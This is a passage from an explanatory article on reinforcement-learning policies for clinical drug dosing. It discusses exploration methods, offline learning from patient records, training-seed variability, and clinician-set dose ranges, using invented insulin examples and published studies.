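# Exploration and predictability in learned clinical dosing policies

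## Learned dosing policies, exploration, and what it means to predict or audit them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its later choices to increase its total score. Drug dosing is also a series of decisions. A clinician sets an insulin rate, watches the patient's blood glucose, and sets the rate again an hour later. Each dose changes the condition that the next dose must treat. Reinforcement learning applied to dosing produces a *dosing policy*, a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a proposed dose or to probabilities over several doses.

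A program that always proposes the dose it currently rates best learns little about the others. *Exploration* means choosing another dose to learn its effect. Exploration makes the proposals harder for doctors and nurses to predict. Its effect on later review is less clear, because a random choice with recorded probabilities is sometimes easier to check than a fixed choice that nobody can explain.

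In an invented example, a patient on a hospital ward receives insulin by continuous intravenous infusion, and someone sets the rate once an hour. The software can propose 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units per hour. This hour the patient's glucose is 190 mg/dL, a little above a common target of 70 to 180, and rising slowly. The policy estimates that 3 units per hour is the best choice for that condition, so 3 is the *greedy dose*. The ward's clinicians allow the software to propose anything from 2 to 4 units per hour for a patient in this condition. This *dose range* includes three of the eight levels. If the policy proposes 2 or 4 because it is exploring, the proposal is an *exploratory dose*.

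### State, reward and long-term value

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, matches the technical terms to clinical ones. The *state* is the patient's condition, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the intervention, which in dosing is the dose. The *reward* is the score that follows the action. Designers usually combine quick signals, such as a change in a severity score, with late ones, such as survival.

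The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen dose. For insulin, this holds only if the state includes enough information about recent meals and earlier doses. Two patients can both have a glucose reading of 190 mg/dL when one has just eaten and the other still has a good deal of insulin acting from earlier doses. Software that receives only the glucose reading will treat them the same way.

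The reward deserves a close look, because somebody has to write it down and the policy will pursue exactly what they wrote. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, trained insulin policies for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They computed a risk from the glucose level x, in mg/dL, and turned it into a reward:

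g(x) = 15.09 · ((ln x)^1.084 − 5.381)²

R(x) = max(5.1 − g(x), 10 · (5.1 − g(x)))

This gives a reward of about 51 at a glucose of 110 mg/dL, roughly zero at 70 and 180, and about −10 at 50 and 250. A further penalty of 10,000 applies if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600. Within that range, time at 50 mg/dL is penalised as much as equal time at 250. Clinicians may well not agree that the two are equally bad. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of insulin-dosing software in 149 hospital patients, counted anything under 54 as clinically significant low glucose but counted high glucose as clinically significant only above 360. A policy can therefore be very good at maximising its reward and still make trade-offs that clinicians would reject.

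The policy's aim is the long-run total of rewards, with later ones counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Frost and colleagues trained with γ at 0.99. With ten-minute steps, a reward one day ahead therefore counts for a little under a quarter of its full weight. The *estimated long-term value* of a dose is the program's estimate of the discounted total reward if the patient receives that dose now and the policy makes every later decision. The greedy dose has the highest estimated value. Looking ahead matters in the insulin example because 10 units per hour might lower the patient's glucose from 190 mg/dL fastest and earn the best reward for the coming hour, but then cause dangerously low glucose. An accurate value estimate puts 10 units per hour well below 3, but an inaccurate one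 may not.

### Why always giving the best-looking dose can fail

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3 units per hour always yields a reward of 0.5, while 4 units yields 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise. The better dose is 4, with an average reward of 0.75. A greedy learner tries each dose once and then always gives the one with the higher average so far. One time in four, the first trial of 4 yields 0, and the learner settles on 3 permanently, because only another trial of 4 could raise that dose's average. The learner can also abandon 4 after a successful first trial, since one success followed by two failures lowers the average for 4 to a third.

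The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) works through a case with the same odds, in which the greedy rule has a 1/4 probability of getting stuck on one action and never trying the best one again. As a result, *regret*, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice, grows in proportion to time. In the insulin version, a stuck learner loses 0.25 in reward per decision for as long as the hospital runs it.

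More data may not fix this. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies learners that know the general form of the reward function but not its exact values. It shows that a greedy learner can get stuck permanently exactly when the true reward function has a "decoy", a false reward function that makes a wrong choice look best but gives the correct reward for that choice. For example, a decoy could be a false dose-response curve that correctly puts 3 units at 0.5 but puts every other dose lower. A greedy learner that believes this curve keeps choosing 3 units, and each further hour confirms the curve at that dose without testing it at any other. Where no decoy exists, knowing how well a poor dose performs is enough to rule it out, so greedy learning succeeds, but so would almost any sensible method.

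This does not yet justify experimenting on patients, because the chance of getting stuck in their theorem, though above zero, can be very small. Differences between patients also help. A learner may give one patient 4 units because that is its best estimate for that patient, and learn something useful for the next. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning works in this way when the reward follows a linear formula and the cases are varied enough. When the only assumption is that similar cases and doses have similar effects, greedy learning almost always fails. The need for deliberate exploration therefore depends on how much is already known about the shape of the insulin response.

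### Where a policy can learn, and who bears the risk

A policy that learns in a simulator can try dangerous doses without putting anyone at risk. Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for use in place of animal studies. Their program could set the infusion anywhere from 0 to 0.5 units per minute, or up to 30 units per hour, three times the top level in the invented example. When a virtual patient's glucose fell below 10 mg/dL, the run ended with a bad score. The first real patients are at risk, though, if their bodies respond in ways that the simulator leaves out.

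*Offline reinforcement learning* uses existing patient records and tries no new doses, so it puts no patient at additional risk while the policy learns. It relies on differences between doctors. For example, one doctor gave 2 units to a patient at 190 mg/dL, another gave 4, and the records show both outcomes. The method has two weaknesses. First, if doctors hardly ever gave 8 units in this state, the estimate for 8 is mostly guesswork, and an over-optimistic guess can make 8 the greedy dose. Second, the patients who received 4 units may have been sicker to begin with, in which case 4 looks worse in the records than it is. Here too, a mistake can harm whoever first receives the policy's doses.

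Learning on live patients lets a program observe a dose's effects instead of guessing them, but the patient who receives an exploratory 4 units this hour bears the risk, and the benefit goes mostly to people treated afterwards. Slivkins and colleagues note that users of online platforms, where the stakes are far lower, may consider such a burden unfair. Frost and colleagues argue that letting a program explore potentially harmful treatments would expose patients to risks that only a formal trial could justify.

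Most offline work has therefore never been tested on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Three had tested their policy in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 had evaluated their policy only on historical data. Only one of the three human trials tested a policy that set a drug dose. The other two concerned deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

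| Furthest form of evaluation | Studies, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Prospective human trial | 3 |
| Simulated environment | 2 |
| Historical records only | 45 |

Frost and colleagues do not explain how they picked the 50, and a review of offline studies excludes policies that learned on live patients, so the count describes only one branch of the field, and only roughly. It is still worrying, because in their own simulated trial, retrospective evaluation was badly over-optimistic when the data were averaged over blocks of time.

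The one drug-dosing trial among the three involved more than one of these settings. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to train a "patient model", which predicts how glucose will change and so serves as a simulator. They then trained the dosing policy against this model, and also trained it to imitate clinicians so that its doses would stay within a reasonable range. On patients from the same source, the model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target band of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. A policy trained against such a model can learn the model's errors as well as the physiology.

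Wang and colleagues then tried the system on 16 patients. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severely low glucose. This is encouraging as a test of feasibility, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the policy's effect from that of ordinary hospital care. Ying and colleagues later compared what appears to be a newer version of the system with dosing by senior physicians. Patients dosed from the software's recommendations spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, against 73.6% for patients whose doses the physicians set. The difference could be due to chance, and the software met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians. Physicians reviewed and confirmed the software's recommendations during morning rounds, so the result reflects the combined performance of software and doctors.

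### Predictability and auditability

*Predictability* is how well someone who knows the patient's state can say beforehand which dose the policy will propose. *Auditability* is whether a reviewer can later reconstruct what the policy proposed, which version proposed it and with what probability, and can judge whether the proposal was justified. A policy can have one without the other, although people often want both and group them under words like "transparency".

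How often physicians accept a policy's recommendations is a poor measure of how well they can predict them. Physicians in the trial by Ying and colleagues adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, but they saw each one before deciding, so the figure measures only agreement. A comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring predictability. It used an expert panel's doses as the reference for 226 insulin doses, and found that the software adjusted the dose in the same direction as the panel and came within 20% of the panel's dose in 81% of cases. A doctor who expected the software to match the panel would have been about right in four cases out of five, which is perhaps unsurprising because the policy learned partly from clinicians.

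A *locked policy* does not change while in use. If such a policy always proposes 3 units per hour in the example state, anyone can predict its proposal by running the software on that state in advance or by checking what it proposed before. But if the policy is a neural network with many thousands of numerical weights, its developers may be unable to give a clinical reason for choosing 3 rather than 2. Perera and colleagues count this opacity among the considerable barriers to clinical use. The log contains outcomes for 3 units in this state but none for 2 or 4, so a reviewer can use it to confirm that the policy behaved consistently, but not to judge whether 3 was a better dose than the alternatives.

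Now suppose that the policy draws at random, proposing 3 units with probability 0.8 and 2 or 4 with probability 0.1 each (these figures are also illustrative), and that the software records the *selection probability*, the probability with which the policy chose the dose it proposed. The best guess about the next dose is now wrong one time in five. But in a log of 1,000 such decisions, a reviewer should find about 100 doses of 4 units, give or take 10 or so. If the log contains 160, something is wrong with the software or the log. And since chance alone decided who received 4 units and who received 3, the reviewer can compare the two groups' outcomes, much as in a small randomised trial.

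Recorded probabilities also help with *off-policy evaluation*, which is estimating how one policy would perform using data collected under another. If the policy had a one-in-ten chance of proposing 4 units, an analyst can give the outcomes of those proposals ten times the weight to estimate what would have happened if it had always proposed 4. Ordinary hospital records don't include these probabilities, so the analyst first has to estimate how likely each doctor was to choose each dose.

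The statistical check can show that the policy as a whole was sound over a thousand decisions, but it does not explain why one patient received 4 units at ten in the morning. The patient's family can be told only that the dose was drawn at random and that clinicians had approved 4 as acceptable. Whether this counts as justification depends on how carefully the dose range was set. The range also makes the policy more predictable. The nurse in the example cannot tell whether the next proposal will be 2, 3 or 4 units, but she can be sure it will not be 8 if the software keeps to the range.

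Retraining can also make a policy's doses hard to predict. A greedy policy never explores, but if its developers retrain it every week, it may propose 3 units for this state on Friday and 4 on Monday. Without a record of the version, a reviewer could not tell which policy produced the dose. A policy that explored while it learned need not explore at the bedside. Frost and colleagues drew doses at random from the policy's probability distribution to generate training data in the simulator, but they evaluated their trained policies using the mean of the distribution, which is always the same for the same inputs.

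## Choosing how the policy explores, or whether it explores at all

Exploration methods differ mainly in how they divide probability among the doses that don't currently look best. The differences are easiest to see without a dose range, so suppose the ward in the insulin example has not yet set its limits of 2 and 4 units per hour, and the software can propose any of its eight levels. The greedy dose is still 3 units per hour. All numbers for this patient are illustrative.

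### Random choices from a list of doses

*Epsilon-greedy* is the simplest rule. With a small probability ε, the software draws a dose at random from the whole list, with every level equally likely. Otherwise it proposes the greedy dose. The random draw can also land on the greedy dose, so with K levels the probabilities are:

P(greedy dose) = 1 − ε + ε/K

P(each other dose) = ε/K

With ε at 0.1 and eight levels, the software proposes 3 units with probability 0.9125 and each other level with probability 0.0125. A nurse who always expects 3 will be right about nine times in ten. Five of the eight levels (0, 1, 6, 8 and 10) lie outside 2 to 4, so 6.25% of proposals do too. If the patient's condition stays the same for 24 hourly decisions, the chance of at least one proposal outside 2 to 4 is 1 − 0.9375²⁴, or about 79%, and the chance of at least one proposal other than the greedy dose is about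 89%. All non-greedy doses are equally likely, however bad they look, so the software proposes 10 units as often as 2. Unless it enforces a range, about one patient in four would get a proposal of 10 units at some point in the day.

*Softmax* exploration does take account of the estimates. It gives each dose a probability that rises with its estimated long-term value Q:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T), summed over all doses b

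The temperature T sets how strongly differences in estimated value affect the choice of dose. Suppose there are only two candidate doses and the temperature is 0.1. If their values are 1.00 and 0.98, softmax chooses the first about 55% of the time and the second about 45%. If the second is worth only 0.50, it is chosen less than 1% of the time. Softmax is therefore least predictable when the doses have similar estimated values, which is also when the choice matters least if the estimates are right.

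| Dose (units per hour) | Estimated value | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.25% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.25% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 91.25% | 44.3% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.25% | 36.3% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.25% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.25% | 0.01% |
| 10 | −0.20 | 1.25% | under 0.001% |

With these invented values, a nurse who expects the softmax policy to propose 3 units will be wrong more than half the time. But only about 3% of its proposals fall outside 2 to 4 units, half the epsilon-greedy rate, and nearly all of those are for 1 or 6 units. Which policy is more predictable depends on whether she wants to know the exact dose or to be sure that it won't be extreme.

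Softmax, however, depends on the accuracy of the value estimates. If the program wrongly valued 10 units at 0.95 instead of −0.20, softmax would propose that dose in about 21% of decisions, while epsilon-greedy would still propose it in only 1.25%. The temperature also has to suit the scale of the rewards. The reward that Frost and colleagues used reaches about 51 per step, so long-term values can run into the thousands, and a temperature of 0.1 would then make softmax practically greedy.

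### Noise around a continuous dose, and entropy bonuses

Some policies propose any dose on a continuous scale instead of choosing from a list. The usual way to explore is then to add Gaussian noise, which means drawing the dose from a bell curve centred on the policy's best guess:

dose = μ(s) + σz

Here μ(s) is the best guess for state s, z is a standard normal random number, and σ sets the size of the noise. With a best guess of 3 and σ at 0.5, the nurse might see 2.7, then 3.4, then 3.1. She will practically never see exactly 3, but about 95% of proposals will be between 2 and 4. Most of the rest will be just outside that range, and a proposal of 6 or more would occur about once in a billion draws. Doubling σ to 1 puts 32% of proposals outside 2 to 4. Noise can also produce negative proposals when the best guess is near zero. If the best guess and σ are both 0.5, about 16% of draws are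 negative, and the software has to replace them with a value the pump can deliver, usually zero.

An *entropy bonus* acts during training. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

A policy's entropy is zero if it always proposes the same dose, and about 2.08 if it picks evenly among eight. Developers add β times the entropy to the training objective so that the policy doesn't settle on one dose too early. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes expected value plus this bonus is exactly a softmax over the doses' values with temperature β.

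A policy trained with the bonus can still choose doses without any randomness when clinicians use it. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, set β at 0.01 for a policy that decides whether to raise, keep or lower the dose after each small group of patients in a first trial of a cancer drug. During training on simulated trials, the policy drew each decision at random according to its probabilities. In the final tests it always took the most probable decision, so a clinician would see no exploratory doses.

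### Exploring where the evidence is thin

The *upper confidence bound* method involves no chance at all. The program adds a bonus to each dose's average reward, and the bonus shrinks as the dose accumulates trials. It then proposes the dose with the highest total. With rewards between 0 and 1, a standard version is:

score(a) = average reward for a + √(2 ln t / n(a))

Here t is the number of decisions so far and n(a) is how many of them used dose a. Suppose the log for our patient's state holds 1,000 decisions: 900 at 3 units with an average reward of 0.75, 90 at 4 units with an average of 0.70, and 10 at 10 units with an average of 0.10. Leaving the other five levels aside, the scores are 0.87, 1.09 and 1.28. The software proposes 10 units, the dose with by far the worst results, because that dose has so few trials. After five more hours at 10 units with the same average reward, 4 units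 would overtake it. A dose with no trials has an unlimited bonus, so the method begins by trying every level once.

Anyone with these counts can work out the next dose exactly, but a nurse who knows only the patient's state can't, because the dose depends on what other patients received. A reviewer can reconstruct each proposed dose from the log. But every selection probability is 0 or 1, so the reviewer loses the built-in comparison that random choice provides.

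*Thompson sampling* explores at random, but how much it explores depends on the evidence. For each dose, the program keeps a probability distribution over what its true value might be. It draws one value from each distribution and proposes the dose with the highest draw. It therefore proposes each dose with the probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, that the dose is the best one. If the estimated values of 3 and 4 units are 0.75 and 0.70, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.05, the program proposes 4 units about 24% of the time. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 0.01, it proposes 4 units about twice in 10,000 decisions. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε would keep exploring at the same rate.

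Clinicians have some influence over exploration through the program's starting assumptions. If they specify that 10 units is probably dangerous for a patient at 190 mg/dL, Thompson sampling will seldom try that dose. The standard upper confidence bound formula does not include such prior knowledge.

### Updates and random seeds

A policy that makes no random choices can still produce a dose the nurse doesn't expect, for example after retraining. If an update swaps the estimates for 3 and 4 units, so that 3 is now worth 0.98 and 4 is worth 1.00, a greedy policy switches completely from 3 to 4 over a difference too small to matter. If those are the only two candidates, a softmax policy goes from choosing 3 units 55% of the time to choosing it 45% of the time, a change ward staff wouldn't notice. Greedy policies are easier to predict between updates, but an update can change their behaviour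 more abruptly.

An updated policy may also be worse than the one it replaces. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares ways of picking the best policy from a training run, notes that performance can drop even in the phase when it is generally improving.

Another reason is randomness in training. Training a neural network usually involves random numbers, for example to set its initial weights. The computer generates these numbers from a starting number called the *random seed*. Two teams with the same data, code and settings but different seeds can end up with different policies, so their recommended doses may differ for a reason that has no clinical meaning.

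The clearest measurements come from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, used the records of 7,956 intensive-care patients. Each hour, their policy recommended one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They trained it five times, changing only the random seed, and counted how often each policy recommended each of the 25 combinations for patients in a test set. The fluid recommendations varied little between policies, but the vasopressor recommendations varied considerably. The five policies had similar estimated values, so the researchers could not tell from the estimates which one was better.

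None of the five policies explored, so a hospital that installed one would see it recommend the same dose whenever the inputs were the same. The hospital would not know that training with another seed would have produced different vasopressor doses.

Lu and colleagues compared totals over all patients and hours. When the totals differ, the policies must disagree about some patients, but the totals don't show how many. Two policies could recommend high doses equally often but for different patients, so they may disagree more than the totals show. The seed also mattered more when the reward counted survival and condition at the end of the stay than when it counted only the immediate change in prognosis. This is a problem because patients care most about the later outcomes.

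In Yuan's simulated cancer trials, the random seed affected safety much more than accuracy. Across five training runs at the lower of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the policy), the trials picked the correct final dose 56.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between runs. The share of patients who received a dose above the acceptable level of toxicity averaged 19.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Relative to the averages, the spread was about 3% for accuracy and 29% for safety. A fixed statistical rule chose the final dose in every run, which probably evened out the differences in accuracy. A team that compared the runs on accuracy alone would have thought them interchangeable. At the higher learning rate, the spread in unsafe dosing was about half as large, so sensitivity to the seed depends on settings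 that clinicians will never see.

Work outside medicine suggests that five runs may not be enough to measure this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers trained five algorithms on six simulated physics tasks and got learning curves that did not overlap between seeds. It also reports that when researchers compared algorithms on video games using five runs per game, a change that did nothing would look like an improvement more than half the time.

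Some clinical studies report more stable results. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) finds that the patient states its policies lead to and the rewards they collect are consistent across five seeds. *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations* (2023) trains policies from five restarts at a time and finds that regret generally varies little between them. The selection procedure still picked a run with low regret when the variation was larger. These results are compatible with the sepsis findings, because both studies checked whether the policies performed alike, and the five sepsis policies also appeared to perform alike. A nurse who wants to know the next dose needs the policies to agree on the dose itself, not only to perform alike.

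As one remedy, Lu and colleagues suggest finding recommendations shared by policies trained under different settings and having experts examine them. A hospital could do the same with policies that differ only in their training seed. If five such policies all recommend 3 units for a patient at 190 mg/dL and rising slowly, the dose does not depend on which of the five seeds was used. If two of them recommend 6 units instead, clinicians should probably decide that case themselves until someone finds out why.

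### Learning only from records

Offline reinforcement learning needs no exploratory doses, but it tends to overvalue doses that doctors rarely gave. The cause is a step in *Q-learning*, the family of methods behind most of the policies in this section. To update its estimate for one hour, the program adds the reward it sees to the best value it expects in the next state s′:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all doses a′

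Taking the maximum favours estimates that happen to be too high. If all eight insulin levels were equally good, and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the eight would be about 0.14 too high on average. Estimates for rare doses have larger errors, so these doses come out highest more often than they should. The error then enters the target for the previous hour, and through it the target for the hour before that.

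If the estimated value of a dose missing from the records is wrong, a trial on a live patient would expose the error, but the records can't. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) calls this problem extrapolation error and notes that function approximation makes it worse. A neural network, for example, will produce a value for 10 units in a given state even if no patient in the records received that dose in that state.

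Lu and colleagues found that their policies were five to seven times as likely as physicians to recommend vasopressors for patients with mild organ failure. For the sickest patients, the policies rarely recommended the highest doses, which physicians commonly gave. One explanation they offer is that the policies extrapolated to unusual choices, though the policies may also have failed to account for how ill the patients were. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the patient's state, the policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point, which they call obviously harmful.

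*Batch-constrained Q-learning* deals with the problem by refusing to consider doses that clinicians seldom chose. A second network estimates G(a|s), the probability that a clinician would give dose a in state s. The policy may choose a dose only if:

G(a|s) / max G(b|s) > τ, with the maximum taken over all doses b

Suppose doctors gave 3 units in 40% of cases like our patient's, 2 units in 25%, 4 units in 20%, 1 unit in 8% and 6 units in 5%. With τ at 0.3, a dose must account for more than 12% of cases, so only 2, 3 and 4 units remain. The program applies the same filter when it looks for the best value in the next state, which stops an inflated estimate for 10 units from spreading to other estimates. These doses happen to match the ward's dose range, but the filter reflects what doctors did in the past, not what anyone judged acceptable. It would also exclude a dose that is right only in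 a rare emergency.

Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. They used 1,911 hospital admissions, six dose levels and a τ of 0.3. The reward was close to +1 when the aPTT, a laboratory measure of how long blood takes to clot, was between 60 and 100 seconds, and close to −1 otherwise. On the test records, the estimated total reward was 3.48 for the batch-constrained policy and −2.47 for the clinicians. Three versions of Q-learning without the constraint scored 0.12, 0.14 and 1.58. The batch-constrained policy also varied less across five seeds than the others.

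This is good evidence that the constraint helps learning, but much weaker evidence that the doses would help patients, because the scores are estimates from historical data and come from the best-performing version found during training. The learned policy also chose higher doses of heparin more often than clinicians did. The constraint allows this because the policy can always choose the highest dose that doctors commonly gave. In the insulin example, it could always propose 4 units where doctors usually gave 3.

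The reward may be part of the reason. It penalizes an aPTT of 110 seconds almost exactly as much as one of 200, although blood that takes longer to clot carries a higher risk of bleeding. Once a patient is well above the range, raising the aPTT further barely changes the reward. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the aPTT alone is a limitation and suggest adding constraints if clinicians find the policy too aggressive.

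*Conservative Q-learning* leaves every dose available but lowers the estimates for unusual ones. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = α · [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded dose) ], summed over all doses a

Reducing the first term lowers the values of all doses, especially those with high values, while reducing the rest of the expression raises the value of the dose the doctor gave. The value of a common dose is both lowered and raised, so it may end up higher or lower than before. The value of a dose that doctors never gave is only lowered, so 10 units would need very good evidence from elsewhere to become the greedy dose. The larger α is, the closer the policy stays to past practice. The adjusted values are deliberately low for rare doses, so a reviewer shouldn't read them as forecasts of how the patient would do.

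With continuous doses, a developer can directly penalise a policy for departing from the clinician's dose. Romero-Hernández and Camara trained policies on 47,144 intensive-care stays to recommend hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other kinds of sedative. Training rewarded a high estimated value and penalised the squared distance between the recommended dose and the clinician's. To further limit overvaluation, they used the lower of two separate value estimates when computing each target.

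They trained one policy to reduce pain alone, and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients whose treatment resembled the pain-only policy were somewhat more likely to die (a correlation of 0.119), while those whose treatment resembled the joint policy were less likely to die (−0.316). Sicker patients get different drugs, so these correlations don't show that following either policy would change who survives. But they suggest that staying close to what clinicians do won't make up for a reward that leaves out something important.

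The same caution applies to a recent insulin study. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a program on the records of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. They report a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL, with 64% of the time spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and describe this as effective control. If both figures describe the same readings, glucose must have been below 70 mg/dL at least 16% of the time for the average to be that low.

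### Exploring only in a simulator

An early policy for dosing propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic, explored only in a simulator before it was used in human volunteers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) built a program that chose one of 15 infusion rates every five seconds, aiming to hold the bispectral index at a target. This index measures consciousness from brain activity on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 is fully awake.

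The program learned on one simulated patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg, whose speed of response varied by up to 25% between sessions. Training took 50 million sessions of 1,000 decisions each. The same training on real patients would have taken almost 8,000 years of continuous anaesthesia.

Moore and colleagues used epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at only 0.01. Most of the variety came from *exploring starts*, in which each session began with a random target and random amounts of propofol already in the simulated body. The program could learn about unusual conditions without reaching them through strange doses. No one could arrange such starts with a real patient. The team compared successive versions of the policy to decide when to stop, cutting the learning rate whenever the difference became small and continuing until the rate was close to zero. A hospital could use a similar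 comparison to see how much an update has changed its policy.

During the volunteer sessions, the program no longer learned and took the best-rated infusion rate for each state from a fixed table. Moore and colleagues considered learning during treatment a viable option, but preferred a fixed policy because it was easier to get approved by the ethics board and would face lower regulatory demands later. They argue that it is easier to show that a system is safe and effective when its policy does not vary.

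If exploration had stayed on, the program would have chosen about seven random rates an hour. Each would have lasted five seconds and delivered at most 5 mg of propofol, so one bad draw would probably have mattered little. In the insulin example, a bad draw lasts an hour. The same ε can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how soon the next decision comes.

The 15 volunteers were healthy and between 18 and 26 years old. Each spent about half an hour at a target of 40 and half an hour at the lighter level of 60, with an electrical stimulus to the thigh partway through to imitate surgery. In their summary, Moore and colleagues report that the index was within 5 points of the target for a median of 85.5% of the time, above their goal of 80%. This doesn't match their figures for the individual volunteers, which have a median of 76.1%, with only four of the 15 reaching 80%. Control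 was better at the lighter level, where the individual figures have a median of 89.1%, compared with 67.2% at the deeper level.

The study had no comparison group. When the target rose from 40 to 60, the program correctly stopped the infusion, but five of the eight volunteers who went through this change seem to have drifted into natural sleep. Their index stayed low, and staff had to wake them with a shake or a spoken command. This did no harm, but it shows that a policy's first real patients can enter a state that never came up in 50 million simulated sessions.

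Later simulator work on the same drug tested whether a policy trained with random choices needs to keep making them in use. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to output, every five seconds, the probability of infusing a fixed dose of 8.35 mg. During training, the program infused the dose at random with that probability. Afterwards they ran the same network in three ways. If the probability is 0.6, the *stochastic* mode infuses the full dose six times in ten, the *deterministic* mode always infuses it, and the *continuous* mode infuses 60% of it, or about 5 mg, every time.

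All three modes kept simulated patients closer to the target than a conventional controller did, and the continuous mode came closest. Its median error was 1.7%, against 3.4% for the conventional controller, though the team had tuned that controller on a single generic patient and might have tuned it better. Random choices were necessary for training the network but did not improve its dosing afterwards. Later propofol research has also used constrained learning, as in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023).

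Because the network had only four inputs, Schamberg and colleagues could plot when it infuses. The plots have a nearly straight boundary, with almost no infusion on one side and almost the full rate on the other. Near that boundary, even the deterministic mode is hard to predict, because a small error in the measured level of consciousness can switch the dose from near zero to near the maximum. A greedy insulin policy could have a similar boundary at, for example, 192 mg/dL, and a nurse who sees 190 on an imperfect glucose meter would not know which side the next reading will fall on.

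## Setting the dose range

Any method of exploration can lead a policy to propose a dose that a doctor would refuse to give, so clinicians rule out such doses in advance. The insulin patient's range of 2 to 4 units per hour would probably result from several limits.

### Kinds of limit

Suppose the infusion has run at 3 units per hour for the past five hours. These limits are invented, like all the figures for this patient:

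| Kind of limit | Rule | Levels it allows this hour |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute dose | Never more than 8 units per hour | 0 to 8 |
| Patient's state | 2 to 6 units while glucose is 180 to 220 and not falling | 2 to 6 |
| Change from the last dose | At most one level up or down per hour | 2 to 4 |
| Cumulative dose | At most 30 units in any six hours | All |
| Contraindication | No insulin while blood potassium is dangerously low | All, as potassium is normal |

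Only 2, 3 and 4 units satisfy every rule. In other cases, the rules can conflict. After five hours at 6 units, the patient would have had 30 units, so the cumulative limit would allow only 0, while the change limit would allow 4, 6 or 8. Clinicians have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority when no dose satisfies both. The change limit also needs an exception for low glucose. If the patient's glucose drops to 60 mg/dL, the nurse should stop the insulin at once instead of lowering the dose one level an hour.

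Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, explain that a rapid decrease in vasopressor dose can cause acute low blood pressure, and a rapid increase can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a new rate takes effect quickly. Intravenous fluids act over hours, so a limit on sudden changes matters less for them.

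Some researchers set limits on the patient's condition instead of the dose. Two projects from June 2026 do this with lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds, for one of its patient groups, a penalty that starts at 2 mmol/L and reaches its maximum at 6 mmol/L. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets its limit for sepsis patients at 8.5 mmol/L, partly to avoid restricting the policy too much. Although the limits apply to different groups of patients, a lactate of 7 mmol/L incurs the full penalty in the first project and is within the limit in the second. A nurse can't tell from either rule which infusion rates the policy may propose, so someone still has to translate the patient's condition into a list of permitted doses.

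### Where the numbers come from

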